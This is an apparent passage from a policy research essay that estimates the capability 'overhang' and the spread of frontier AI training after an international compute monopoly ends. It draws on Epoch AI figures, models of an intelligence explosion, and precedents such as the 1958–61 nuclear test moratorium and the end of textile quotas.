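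Treating half of the software gain as latent is probably too pessimistic, because most recent improvements seem to work at any scale. If outsiders could use all of the gain during the monopoly, they would already be at 2.4 when it ended, and the overhang would shrink to 2.0. Their potential would still be 4.4, which is 0.9 beyond the moderate body. The slow body, at 2.0, would have fallen behind the outsiders before the monopoly ended, even though the outsiders had obeyed the ban throughout.

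A lower ceiling prevents that but makes the jump bigger. Suppose governments set the ceiling 2 OOM below the largest earlier runs, which is roughly where MAGIC's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP now lies, and let companies keep the models they already have. With 1.2 OOM of usable gains, the new models that outsiders are allowed to train never become as good as their old ones, so outsiders are still at 0 when the monopoly ends and the overhang is 4.4 OOM. The overshoot doesn't change, because the ceiling affects neither what outsiders could build afterwards nor what the exclusive body has built.

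The last row of the table also depends on the exclusive body keeping its secrets. Suppose the body reached 4.4 OOM with runs 1.5 OOM larger than at the start and methods 2.9 OOM better. If those methods leaked at the opening, outsiders could combine them with their own 2.0 OOM of hardware and reach 4.9 OOM, half an OOM beyond anything the body had tested.

### Faster software and longer phases

The software rate is the least certain number in the example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The author adds that the guess might change "depending on the day". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of 3×, 3.5× and 10× a year, and uses 3× in its own calculations.

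The next table shows the overhang in OOMs for different rates and lengths, with the other assumptions unchanged:

| Software gain per year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 50× | 2.5 | 6.2 | 12.5 |

The overhang is less sensitive to the rate of software progress than the total software gain is, because only the latent half of any gain adds to the overhang. Raising the rate from 2x to 10x a year multiplies the total gain over five years by more than 3,000, but it multiplies the overhang by only about 55 (1.7 OOM).

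Outsiders may not keep up the frontier's rate of improvement anyway. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better methods have cut the cost of pretraining by 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over five years, that would give outsiders 0.9 OOM of usable gains out of a total of 2.0, which is close to the half assumed above. (Much of the difference between the two rates comes from the switch to transformers, though, so it is weak evidence about future methods.)

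*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which progress depends even more directly on compute. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. By that reasoning, a ban that slowed the outsiders' compute growth would also slow their research, and they would have less to release when the monopoly ended.

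The overshoot depends on the difference in pace between what outsiders could build and what the exclusive body does build. In the main example, the outsiders' potential grows by 0.88 OOM a year. A moderate body that advances by 0.7 OOM a year falls behind by 0.4 OOM in two years, 0.9 in five and 1.8 in ten. A slow body that advances by 0.4 OOM a year falls behind by 1.0, 2.4 and 4.8 OOM over the same periods. If the exclusive body keeps pace with the outsiders' potential, there is no overshoot, however long the phase lasts.

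Faster software helps both sides about equally as long as the exclusive body uses the same published methods, so it has little effect on this comparison. It matters if the body refuses to adopt those methods, for instance because its researchers don't trust a new way of training.

The ten-year column is more a calculation than a forecast, because it assumes that the outsiders' largest possible run keeps growing at 0.4 OOM a year, or 10,000-fold over the decade. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects growth to slow because the largest data centres take years to build. The column still shows that the length of the phase matters at least as much as the disputed software rate. A ten-year phase with software improving twofold a year leaves a larger overhang than a five-year phase with software improving tenfold a year.

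### How much capability does an OOM buy?

Capability grows much more slowly than compute. Cunningham and colleagues find that scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, by about 15 points for each tenfold increase. Each further gain of 15 points therefore takes about ten times as much compute as the last. An overhang of 3.2 OOM, or 1,600 times the effective compute, would add about 48 points, equal to a little over three years of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

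Davidson and Houlden get much the same conversion by treating one order of magnitude of effective compute as about a year of recent progress. They note that three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model. The jump in the example would be about as big as either of those steps. The overshoot beyond the slow body would be most of such a step, and the overshoot beyond the moderate body would be slightly less than a year's progress.

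Part of the gain would be more and faster copies. Davidson and Houlden quote a guess that a gain of 6 orders of magnitude in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many copies, thinking 4 times as fast, each significantly more capable.

These conversions assume that a gain in software is worth as much as an equal gain in hardware, and that outsiders have enough data for the larger run. The second assumption may fail. Under the rule that developers adopted in 2022, the size of a model and the amount of its training data should grow in proportion, so a run 100 times larger than before, as in the example, needs about ten times as much data. Outsiders who had spent five years training small models would have had little reason to collect that much.

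Epoch AI suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of what researchers have counted as software progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the changes in its design seem far too small to explain that. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models. If those data sets are private, outsiders could know every published algorithm and still miss a large part of the gain.

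Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is one way around this if outsiders have access to the exclusive body's models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed 3% of the compute. But the student model normally ends up slightly weaker than its teacher, so distillation helps outsiders catch up but does little to help them overshoot.

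The size of the jump is also uncertain because there isn't enough public data to say how fast the later stages of training are improving. The jump would be smaller if outsiders could use more of that improvement while staying below the ceiling.

Outsiders are most likely to lack data and experience, and both matter most for the part of the jump beyond the exclusive body's level. Given the growth rates in the example, the 4.4 OOM is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what outsiders could do soon after the opening than as a prediction.

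### When AI does the research

If the jump gives outsiders systems that can do AI research, progress could stay faster afterwards instead of returning to an ordinary pace once they have used up their overhang. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains why software improvements alone could cause this. Developers can put an improved AI system to work on the next round of research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

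Davidson and Houlden simulate such a feedback loop. They start from a company with AI that could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. They hold the company's compute constant and ask how long each doubling of software would take compared with the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and p measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress slows.

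Their median guesses are 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p. They also guess that the AI researchers would make software progress 8 times faster from the start. They assume that software now doubles every three months, counting extra ability as extra copies, so the first doubling would take about 11 days and each later one about 3% less time than the one before. The loop eventually stops because software can't improve forever, and they put the remaining room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

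Running the model many times with input values from across their ranges gives a roughly 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. The chance of compressing progress into four months is about 40% for more than three years' worth and 10% for more than ten.

Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and their estimate of r is rough. They start with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision, and raise it to about 4 because better training also makes models more capable and later stages of training help too. They then lower it to 1.2, mainly because compute would no longer be growing and the easy improvements would be gone. Each adjustment is reasonable, but most are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

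Tadepalli objects that this kind of model lets a large number of mediocre researchers stand in for one brilliant one. In his model, AI must improve in two ways. It must become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit progress. It must also become more efficient, or a fixed number of chips will have to cover more and more tasks. Both improve fast enough in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this isn't a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

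Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful that AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They calculate that it would do so if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

That threshold assumes that software improves threefold each year. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the current 9% would already be enough. Tadepalli also finds that the rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty in his results. Whether the jump would happen only once therefore depends largely on the most uncertain number in the worked example.

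All three models hold compute fixed. Epoch AI notes that fixed compute could stop an explosion, since many software gains may appear only when developers also train on a larger scale. This limit would matter least right after an opening. In the worked example, outsiders could increase their largest training run 100-fold while AI was taking over their research. They would not face the shortage that the models assume until they were using all of that hardware.

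The result would then depend on how much effective compute AI needs before it can take over research. Suppose the threshold in the worked example is 4.0 OOM. The moderate body, at 3.5, has never had such a system, but outsiders could build one soon after the opening. If they then made three years of progress in one year, they would go from 4.4 to 7.4 OOM, and the overshoot would grow from 0.9 to 3.9 OOM.

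If the threshold is at 3.0 instead, the exclusive body crosses it first. If it lets the explosion run, the same three years of progress would take it to 6.0, well beyond the 4.4 that outsiders could reach, so their whole jump would be catch-up. But Forethought wants a monopoly largely so that the developer can slow down at this stage. If the exclusive body does slow down and is still at 3.5 when the monopoly ends, outsiders can run the same feedback loop while competing with one another, without the monopolist's freedom to pause.

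## How many actors could use the opening, and how soon?

Lifting the ban would give everyone permission on the same day. Far fewer actors could pay for a frontier system, and fewer still would have the chips and people to build one quickly.

### What cheaper computing does

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a dollar spent on training buys a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this in two steps:

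b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

The first function converts an investment of i dollars into b computing operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The second converts those operations into performance p and improves as researchers find better methods.

Progress in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the richest developers reach levels that nobody had reached before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced this distinction and applied it to training data. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

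In an open market the two effects go together. Smaller developers reach the point where the leaders used to be, and by then the leaders have moved on. A ceiling on training interrupts this, because no outsider can buy more than C operations for one run, however rich it is:

b = min(f_h(i), C)

Each year more outsiders can afford a training run at the legal ceiling, while the richest can't exceed it and can improve only through better methods. Pilz and colleagues expect much the same for tasks with a natural limit, such as reading handwritten digits, where leaders run out of room to improve and others catch up. So after a long exclusive phase, many outsiders could be roughly level with one another. The opening would let the richest pull away, but it would also let many others make larger runs that had become affordable while still illegal.

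### How many could pay?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites estimates that training GPT-2 cost $50,000, GPT-3 $2.1 million and GPT-4 $41 million. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a frontier training programme in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a single large run will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds.

If hardware improves by 49% a year and methods improve threefold a year, the cost of matching the result of a $1 billion training run falls to $100 million in about 18 months and to $10 million in about three years. With cheaper hardware alone, reaching those costs would take almost 6 years and almost 12 years.

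Suppose an actor will put a tenth of its AI budget into one run, since developers use much of their research compute on experiments and also have to serve customers. Some budgets are public. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections for the largest American and Chinese technology companies. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists national programmes, including India's, at 103 billion rupees, and a South Korean plan for 260,000 GPUs. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that 100,000 GPUs cost $3 to $5 billion, so the Korean chips would cost $8 to $13 billion, shared among several owners.

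| Cost of the run | AI budget needed | Examples of large enough budgets | Actors able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | OpenAI ($50 billion); Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle ($764 billion together); Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent ($102 billion together) | about 10 |
| $100 million | $1 billion | Also India's programme (a little over $1 billion) and owners of the Korean chips | a few dozen |
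| $10 million | $100 million | Also smaller national programmes and well-funded start-ups | probably over 100 |

The first count is the number of companies listed in that row. Some of the four Chinese companies may fall short, and Anthropic probably belongs on the list. The other two counts are guesses, since nobody publishes a full list of AI budgets. Government spending gives a loose upper limit for part of the second row. The Korea Times' *Who controls data controls the future* (2026) puts worldwide spending on "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national control, at a reported $100 billion or more for 2026. That could fund at most about 100 programmes of $1 billion each.

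Many actors that can pay for a training run will not do one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25, so a threshold ten times lower only about doubles the number of models. The forecast counts models rather than developers, and one company may release several, but it is a reason to expect fewer entrants than the table allows.

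The same arithmetic gives the price of matching the exclusive body. In the earlier five-year example, methods improved by 2.4 orders of magnitude (OOM), and cheaper hardware at 49% a year adds 0.87 OOM. If the largest run before the ban cost $1 billion, then reaching the body's level, B, costs:

$1 billion × 10^(B − 2.4 − 0.87)

Matching the slow body (2.0 OOM) would cost about $55 million, the moderate one (3.5) about $1.7 billion, and the fast one (4.4) about $14 billion. The real costs would be higher, because these estimates assume that outsiders know all the methods and have enough data. Even so, dozens of actors could afford to match a slow body, but only a few could match a fast one. So when the body is cautious, outsiders have more untested territory ahead of them, and more of them are able to enter it.

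If the exclusive body gave every member state the same systems when the monopoly ended, the number of actors at its level would equal the number of members, no matter how much a training run cost.

### Which countries have the chips?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they wait, and treats the spread of chips as one way they could lose that ability. He writes that most AI chips are in American data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly through legal sales and smuggling. He also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. He rates the inability to track existing chips as difficult to reverse.

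The American share of new AI compute is rising. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and production data, estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, puts the American share at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

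Barnett's claim still holds despite this because the total has grown so fast. If manufacturers had sold about 6.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024 and 20 million a year later, the stock outside the United States rose from roughly 2.6 million to 6.3 million, even as its share fell. The absolute number matters more than the share for an opening, because a country needs enough chips for one large run, regardless of how many more the United States has.

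China has the largest stock of AI chips outside the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely, but gives this figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the Chinese total. China's chips are scattered, though. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. At 40% of peak performance, it would need about nine months for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, compared with 19 days for Colossus 2.

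Other governments are trying to join. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a Saudi target of more than six gigawatts by 2034. For comparison, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide in 2024.

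A country that hosts chips does not necessarily control them. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are partners in the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, and in November 2026 the US Department of Commerce introduced new export restrictions aimed at overseas data centres. An opening would lift the ban on training but not those controls. Ownership has also become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the share held by the five largest American cloud companies rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Over the next few years, the number of countries with enough chips for a large training run will probably grow faster than the number of independent organisations that could start one.

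Governments own little of this hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its data set rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data set covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the shift is large enough that companies would almost certainly be the first to use an opening.

### From permission to a frontier system

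A company that spent the exclusive phase running models for customers would first have to divert some of those chips to training. It would lose revenue, but the training needn't take long. With 500,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about two months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) were each using between 600,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training and half to serving users. During a ban the research share would presumably be much smaller, so there would be more chips to switch over.

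Chips that serve customers may be spread across many sites. Distributed training splits one run between separate clusters, and Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups both keep publishing research on it. If that research continues through the exclusive phase, outsiders could start without waiting for a single giant site. Otherwise they may have to wait two years for a gigawatt-scale site, although smaller sites can be ready sooner. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 GPUs of Colossus 1 in 122 days, in an existing factory building in Memphis.

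Recruiting can overlap with construction, and outsiders who know the opening date can do much of both beforehand. They cannot legally do the large training run early, or any later training that counts towards the treaty's ceiling. A careful developer would also want a few runs of intermediate size, because a problem that doesn't show up in a small model can ruin a large one. After the main run, developers do post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools, and then they test it. There is little public data on how long these last steps take. Half a year from opening day to a finished system seems about the minimum for a well-prepared company.

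Companies that came late to the frontier have taken longer than that. Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. Its first model, Grok-1, appeared that November and was well behind GPT-4. Its first model to lead a major public ranking was Grok 3, which came top of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from unnamed models, in February 2025, 23 months after the company was incorporated. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus, xAI's supercomputer, at $7 billion by March 2025.

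Meta started from a better position. It had chips, data and an experienced AI division, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed users in April 2025. At the end of June, Mark Zuckerberg reorganised the work under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months later. (A release date doesn't prove that a model equals the best of its rivals, so nine months may be too short as a measure of catching up.)

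At the opening, former frontier companies that kept their chips would be in a position similar to Meta's, and new companies or governments would be in one similar to xAI's. On that evidence, a handful of systems might appear within the first year, with most newcomers arriving in the second year or later.

### How far behind are the followers?

The speed of catch-up can also be judged by how far followers trail the leaders at any one time. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that US developers lead Chinese ones by about 6.5 months, according to Heffernan's article, a secondary source. The institute calculates that the American advantage in training compute, about 16-fold, should produce a 13-month lead, and it attributes the difference to Chinese developers' distillation of American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusations of distillation unfounded.

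Followers seem to catch up in ordinary conversation well before they catch up in harder technical work. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, a gap that means users would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. But a joint American and British assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

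Many leading Chinese developers, including the makers of Kimi K3, publish their models' weights, so the Chinese lag is also a rough measure of the open-weight lag. Suppose a company reached a new capability level six months after the opening, and an open-weight developer matched it half a year later. Anyone with a modest cluster could then run a model at that level without paying to train it. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a few, and that the weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte. The number of organisations with a frontier-level system could therefore grow from a handful to thousands within a year or two, even if only a dozen could ever train one.

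### Why these examples may mislead

xAI and Meta could both hire people who had recently built frontier models elsewhere. xAI's founding team came largely from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories, and Meta offered enormous pay packages to researchers from its competitors. Pilz and colleagues note that, since frontier developers stopped publishing their methods, improvements have spread mainly through employees who change companies. After a five-year monopoly, the only people with such recent experience would be the exclusive body's own staff.

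Both companies could also study rival products while developing their own, and customers had already shown which abilities they would pay for. Chinese developers had the same advantages, and the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation alone halved their lag. If the international monopoly kept its models inside a sealed facility, as MAGIC would, followers could not distil them.

The jump in scale would also be unusually large. xAI went through two weaker generations of Grok before its first leading model, and each gave its engineers practice. In the five-year example, outsiders could afford a training run 100 times larger than any they had been allowed to do. They could attempt it immediately and risk an expensive failure, or work up to it over several runs, which would take months longer.

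Some differences would let outsiders use an opening faster than these examples suggest. xAI had to buy its chips during a shortage, whereas outsiders might already own more chips than they could use. They would also have years of published research to draw on, and the permitted AI systems of the time could help write and debug their training code.

### Can a field forget how?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, is the best-known argument that a ban can destroy skill. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job alongside others who can already do it, and it is hard to put into writing. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories and concluded that designing a bomb depends heavily on tacit judgement. If all design and testing stopped for long enough, the last experienced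 designers would retire, and a later government would have to reinvent part of the craft even if it had the documents.

Early nuclear history gives them some support. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union needed four even with detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain took more than five from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. But both countries had to build reactors and produce plutonium first, so lost skill doesn't account for all of the delay. At an opening, the chips, which are the equivalent of plutonium, could already be in data centres.

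Training a very large model also takes tacit knowledge. Engineers learn to recognise a run that is going wrong, to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and to judge which results from small models will hold in big ones. How much of this skill would fade depends on the compute ceiling. Under Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP, outsiders could still do runs that occupy a huge cluster for weeks, so they would lose little. Under MAGIC's 10^24 FLOP, the largest legal run would take half an hour on Colossus 2, and a new graduate could work for ten years without seeing a long one. Even so, most of today's frontier engineers would still be working after five years, though out of practice, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a break long enough for a whole generation to leave.

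A monopoly, unlike a pause, also preserves expertise in one place. Its staff would be the world's most experienced builders of large models, and outsiders would compete to hire them at the opening. Britain's bomb programme is a precedent, since its leader, William Penney, and several of his colleagues had worked at Los Alamos. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would be hard to justify once similar projects were legal, and they would not stop staff from going home to advise their own governments.

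In Forethought's version, each company that the project had hired would still have its team intact when the monopoly ended. That team would have just built the world's best systems, and it could begin its next training run as soon as it had the chips, while everyone else was still recruiting. Barnett observes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier today. If that remains true, the number of experienced teams that former staff and contractors can form will limit the first wave of entrants more than money will.

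## Have other restrictions been followed by a surge when they ended?

Some quotas and monopolies were followed by a surge when they ended. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for precedents for the surge that some people expect in AI and concluded that there were no good ones. But he mostly looked at technologies that had paused and resumed, which are less like an international monopoly on frontier AI than quotas and other monopolies are.

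### Heninger's search

Heninger started from the idea that progress in a technology depends partly on some important input, as AI depends on chips and fast cars depend on engines. A precedent for an AI overhang would need a clear upward trend, then a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a law. The input would have to keep improving during the pause, and progress afterwards would have to be unusually fast until the technology returned to its old trend. He excluded pauses that happened because the next technical step was hard, since they can't be used to predict what happens when a government lifts a ban.

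He looked at several hundred graphs, mainly from two collections. One is the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them tracking a technology's cost and output over time. The other is AI Impacts' set of 21 case studies of technological progress.

The land speed record came closest to such a surge. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and the record rose little until 1963. During that time engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record climbed extremely fast for two years. It then stalled again without quite reaching the level that the trend of the 1920s and 1930s predicted.

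Heninger gave this case limited weight because so few people were trying. Even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. With more at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier. That explanation wouldn't apply under a ceiling on training, because the ceiling would limit even the richest developer.

The graphs for optical cables and particle accelerators look even more like an overhang, with slow progress followed by rapid growth. But in both cases progress slowed because engineers had got most of what they could out of the old designs. Heninger's example of a ban that a government completely reversed is Prohibition in the United States, which lasted from 1920 to 1933. During those years, American industry became much more efficient and other countries went on producing alcohol. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost data for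 before and after, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

He suggested three reasons for the lack of precedents. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the coalition behind it still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry it restrained has less money and influence. In 1974, for instance, American scientists suspended all experiments with recombinant DNA, and a year later they replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines. A ban also makes a field less exciting to investors and students, so fewer of them enter it. And it reduces demand for the input, which then improves more slowly.

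A monopoly would weaken the arguments about excitement and demand, since frontier development would continue inside the exclusive body. It might strengthen the argument about coalitions, because that body and its leading members would benefit from keeping everyone else out.

A reader proposed the US Navy as a better precedent. An international treaty limited the great powers' battleships from 1922 until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The reader calculated that the American aircraft carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. Heninger checked the tonnage of the great powers' navies and saw something like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the others. A naval history blogger convinced him that these figures were unreliable, with some off by a factor of about ten. The bigger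 problem is that the United States was at war and would have built many ships even if no treaty had restricted it earlier.

In the main reply to Heninger, a commenter on the AI Impacts post argued that most technologies stall without research on the technology itself, so nothing builds up while that research is stopped. AI, by contrast, may be limited mainly by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

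The record cars fit this reply well, because the aircraft industry paid for the jet engine and would have done so even if nobody had cared about fast cars. For AI, the reply is only partly right, because a ban would also slow chip-making somewhat and developers would lose practice. But Heninger's graphs don't refute the reply. Of the cases he describes, only the record cars clearly had both an outside interruption and an input that kept improving, and their progress did surge. Heninger himself thought an overhang plausible enough to worry about, but expected AI progress to resume at the old pace or more slowly.

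### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated over a permanent ban. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023), the Kremlin abruptly ended the moratorium with an announcement on 31 August 1961. The Soviet Union resumed testing the next day.

The numbers of Soviet tests in the table come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and the estimates of their total explosive energy come from Norris and Cochran's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. One megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.

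| Year | Soviet tests | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 16 | 6.2 |
| 1958 | 34 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 86.4 |
| 1962 | 79 | 133.8 |

Whether the Soviet Union overshot its earlier trend depends on the measure and the baseline. It averaged 34.5 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, almost exactly the number for 1958, so by that measure it only made up for the tests it had skipped. The yield averaged 55 megatons a year, more than three times the 1958 figure. But yield had been growing almost threefold a year since 1956, and if that had continued, the 1961 tests alone would have totaled nearly 400 megatons. Three years of data are too few to decide which baseline is fair.

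The yield figures also depend on a handful of explosions, with the five largest accounting for 58% of the energy released in 1961 and 1962. The most powerful, on 30 October 1961, had an official yield of 50 megatons, though Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005), in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*, consider 58 megatons more reliable. Even the lower figure is more than three times the yield of the previous largest explosion, the American Bravo test of 1954.

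The Soviet government had used the moratorium to prepare. Khalturin and colleagues report that it built an extensive new test area on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in those years, specifically for explosions of around 100 megatons. President Kennedy said in a March 1962 speech that the Soviet Union had been secretly preparing the tests for many months. It could prepare because it alone knew when the moratorium would end.

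The United States was slower to resume full testing. It resumed underground tests on 15 September 1961 but did not begin its main series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. In a discussion recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that underground testing was much slower than expected and gave much poorer measurements. The Americans also surged once they were ready, carrying out 96 tests in 1962, up from 77 in 1958.

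Kennedy's speech also illustrates how research suffers when people can't run experiments. According to the transcript in Footage Farm's *1962 Presidential Speech President Kennedy on Disarmament and Testing* (1962), American scientists had repeatedly analysed the results of their 1958 atmospheric tests and could learn nothing more without new data. This supports Stein-Perlman's point that developers lose the benefit of iteration during a ban. A surge still followed, but it consisted partly of experiments that would otherwise have taken place years earlier.

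Kennedy had drawn a lesson from the episode by January 1963, when he said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* that the United States would stay ready to resume testing at any time and did not intend to accept another indefinite moratorium. If governments reacted to an AI treaty in the same way, they would keep large clusters and trained staff in reserve from the start, which would make the overhang larger than commercial motives alone would.

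The moratorium ended because one party walked out, and a monopoly on frontier AI could end the same way. The state that left would know the date in advance and could have a training run ready, while other outsiders would be caught unprepared, as the Americans were in September 1961. One important difference is that the moratorium was a pause, whereas the exclusive body running an AI monopoly would have carried on working, and the departing state would have to compete with it.

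### Textile quotas

The end of textile quotas was different because everyone knew the date ten years ahead. Rich countries had limited imports of clothing and textiles for decades, from 1974 under a treaty, the Multifibre Arrangement. A new agreement in 1995 required them to phase out the quotas in four steps. *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA) and the Agreement on Textiles* (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2010) gives the share of its import volume that each country had to free at each step: 16% in 1995, 17% in 1998, 18% in 2002, and the last 49% on 1 January 2005. The quotas still in place also had to grow faster at each step, so that one growing by 6% a year in 1994 would be growing by about 11% a year after 2002.

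The importing countries made the phase-out much less gradual than it sounds, because they could choose which products to free first. The United States started with goods such as tents and life jackets, on which it had no quotas, and left most of the products that mattered to its own manufacturers until the end. Industry analysts sometimes called the final step a "cliff", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Clothing and Textile Trade with China and the World*.

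China did not benefit from the first two steps because it did not join the World Trade Organization until December 2001. But the Jamestown Foundation's *The Geopolitical Challenge of Chinese Textile Exports* describes how China built more factory capacity than it needed, to be ready when the quotas expired.

In 2005 Chinese exports of all textiles and clothing to the United States rose 39% by volume, and exports of the newly freed products rose about 270%. For some products the jump was much larger. Brambilla and colleagues list the old quotas, the exports that followed and the new limits that the United States then negotiated, here in millions of dozens:

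| Chinese product | Quota, 2004 | Exports, 2005 | New quota, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton knitted shirts | 2.5 | 20.6 | 20.8 |
| Cotton trousers | 2.4 | 18.4 | 19.7 |
| Sweaters | 1.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Underwear | 5.3 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

The increase was steepest at the start. According to *45 Years of "Temporary" Protectionism End in 2009*, exports of the freed products in the first four months of 2005 were on average just over 400% higher than a year earlier, and exports of cotton knitted shirts were over 1,200% higher. The full-year figures are lower partly because importing countries reimposed limits.

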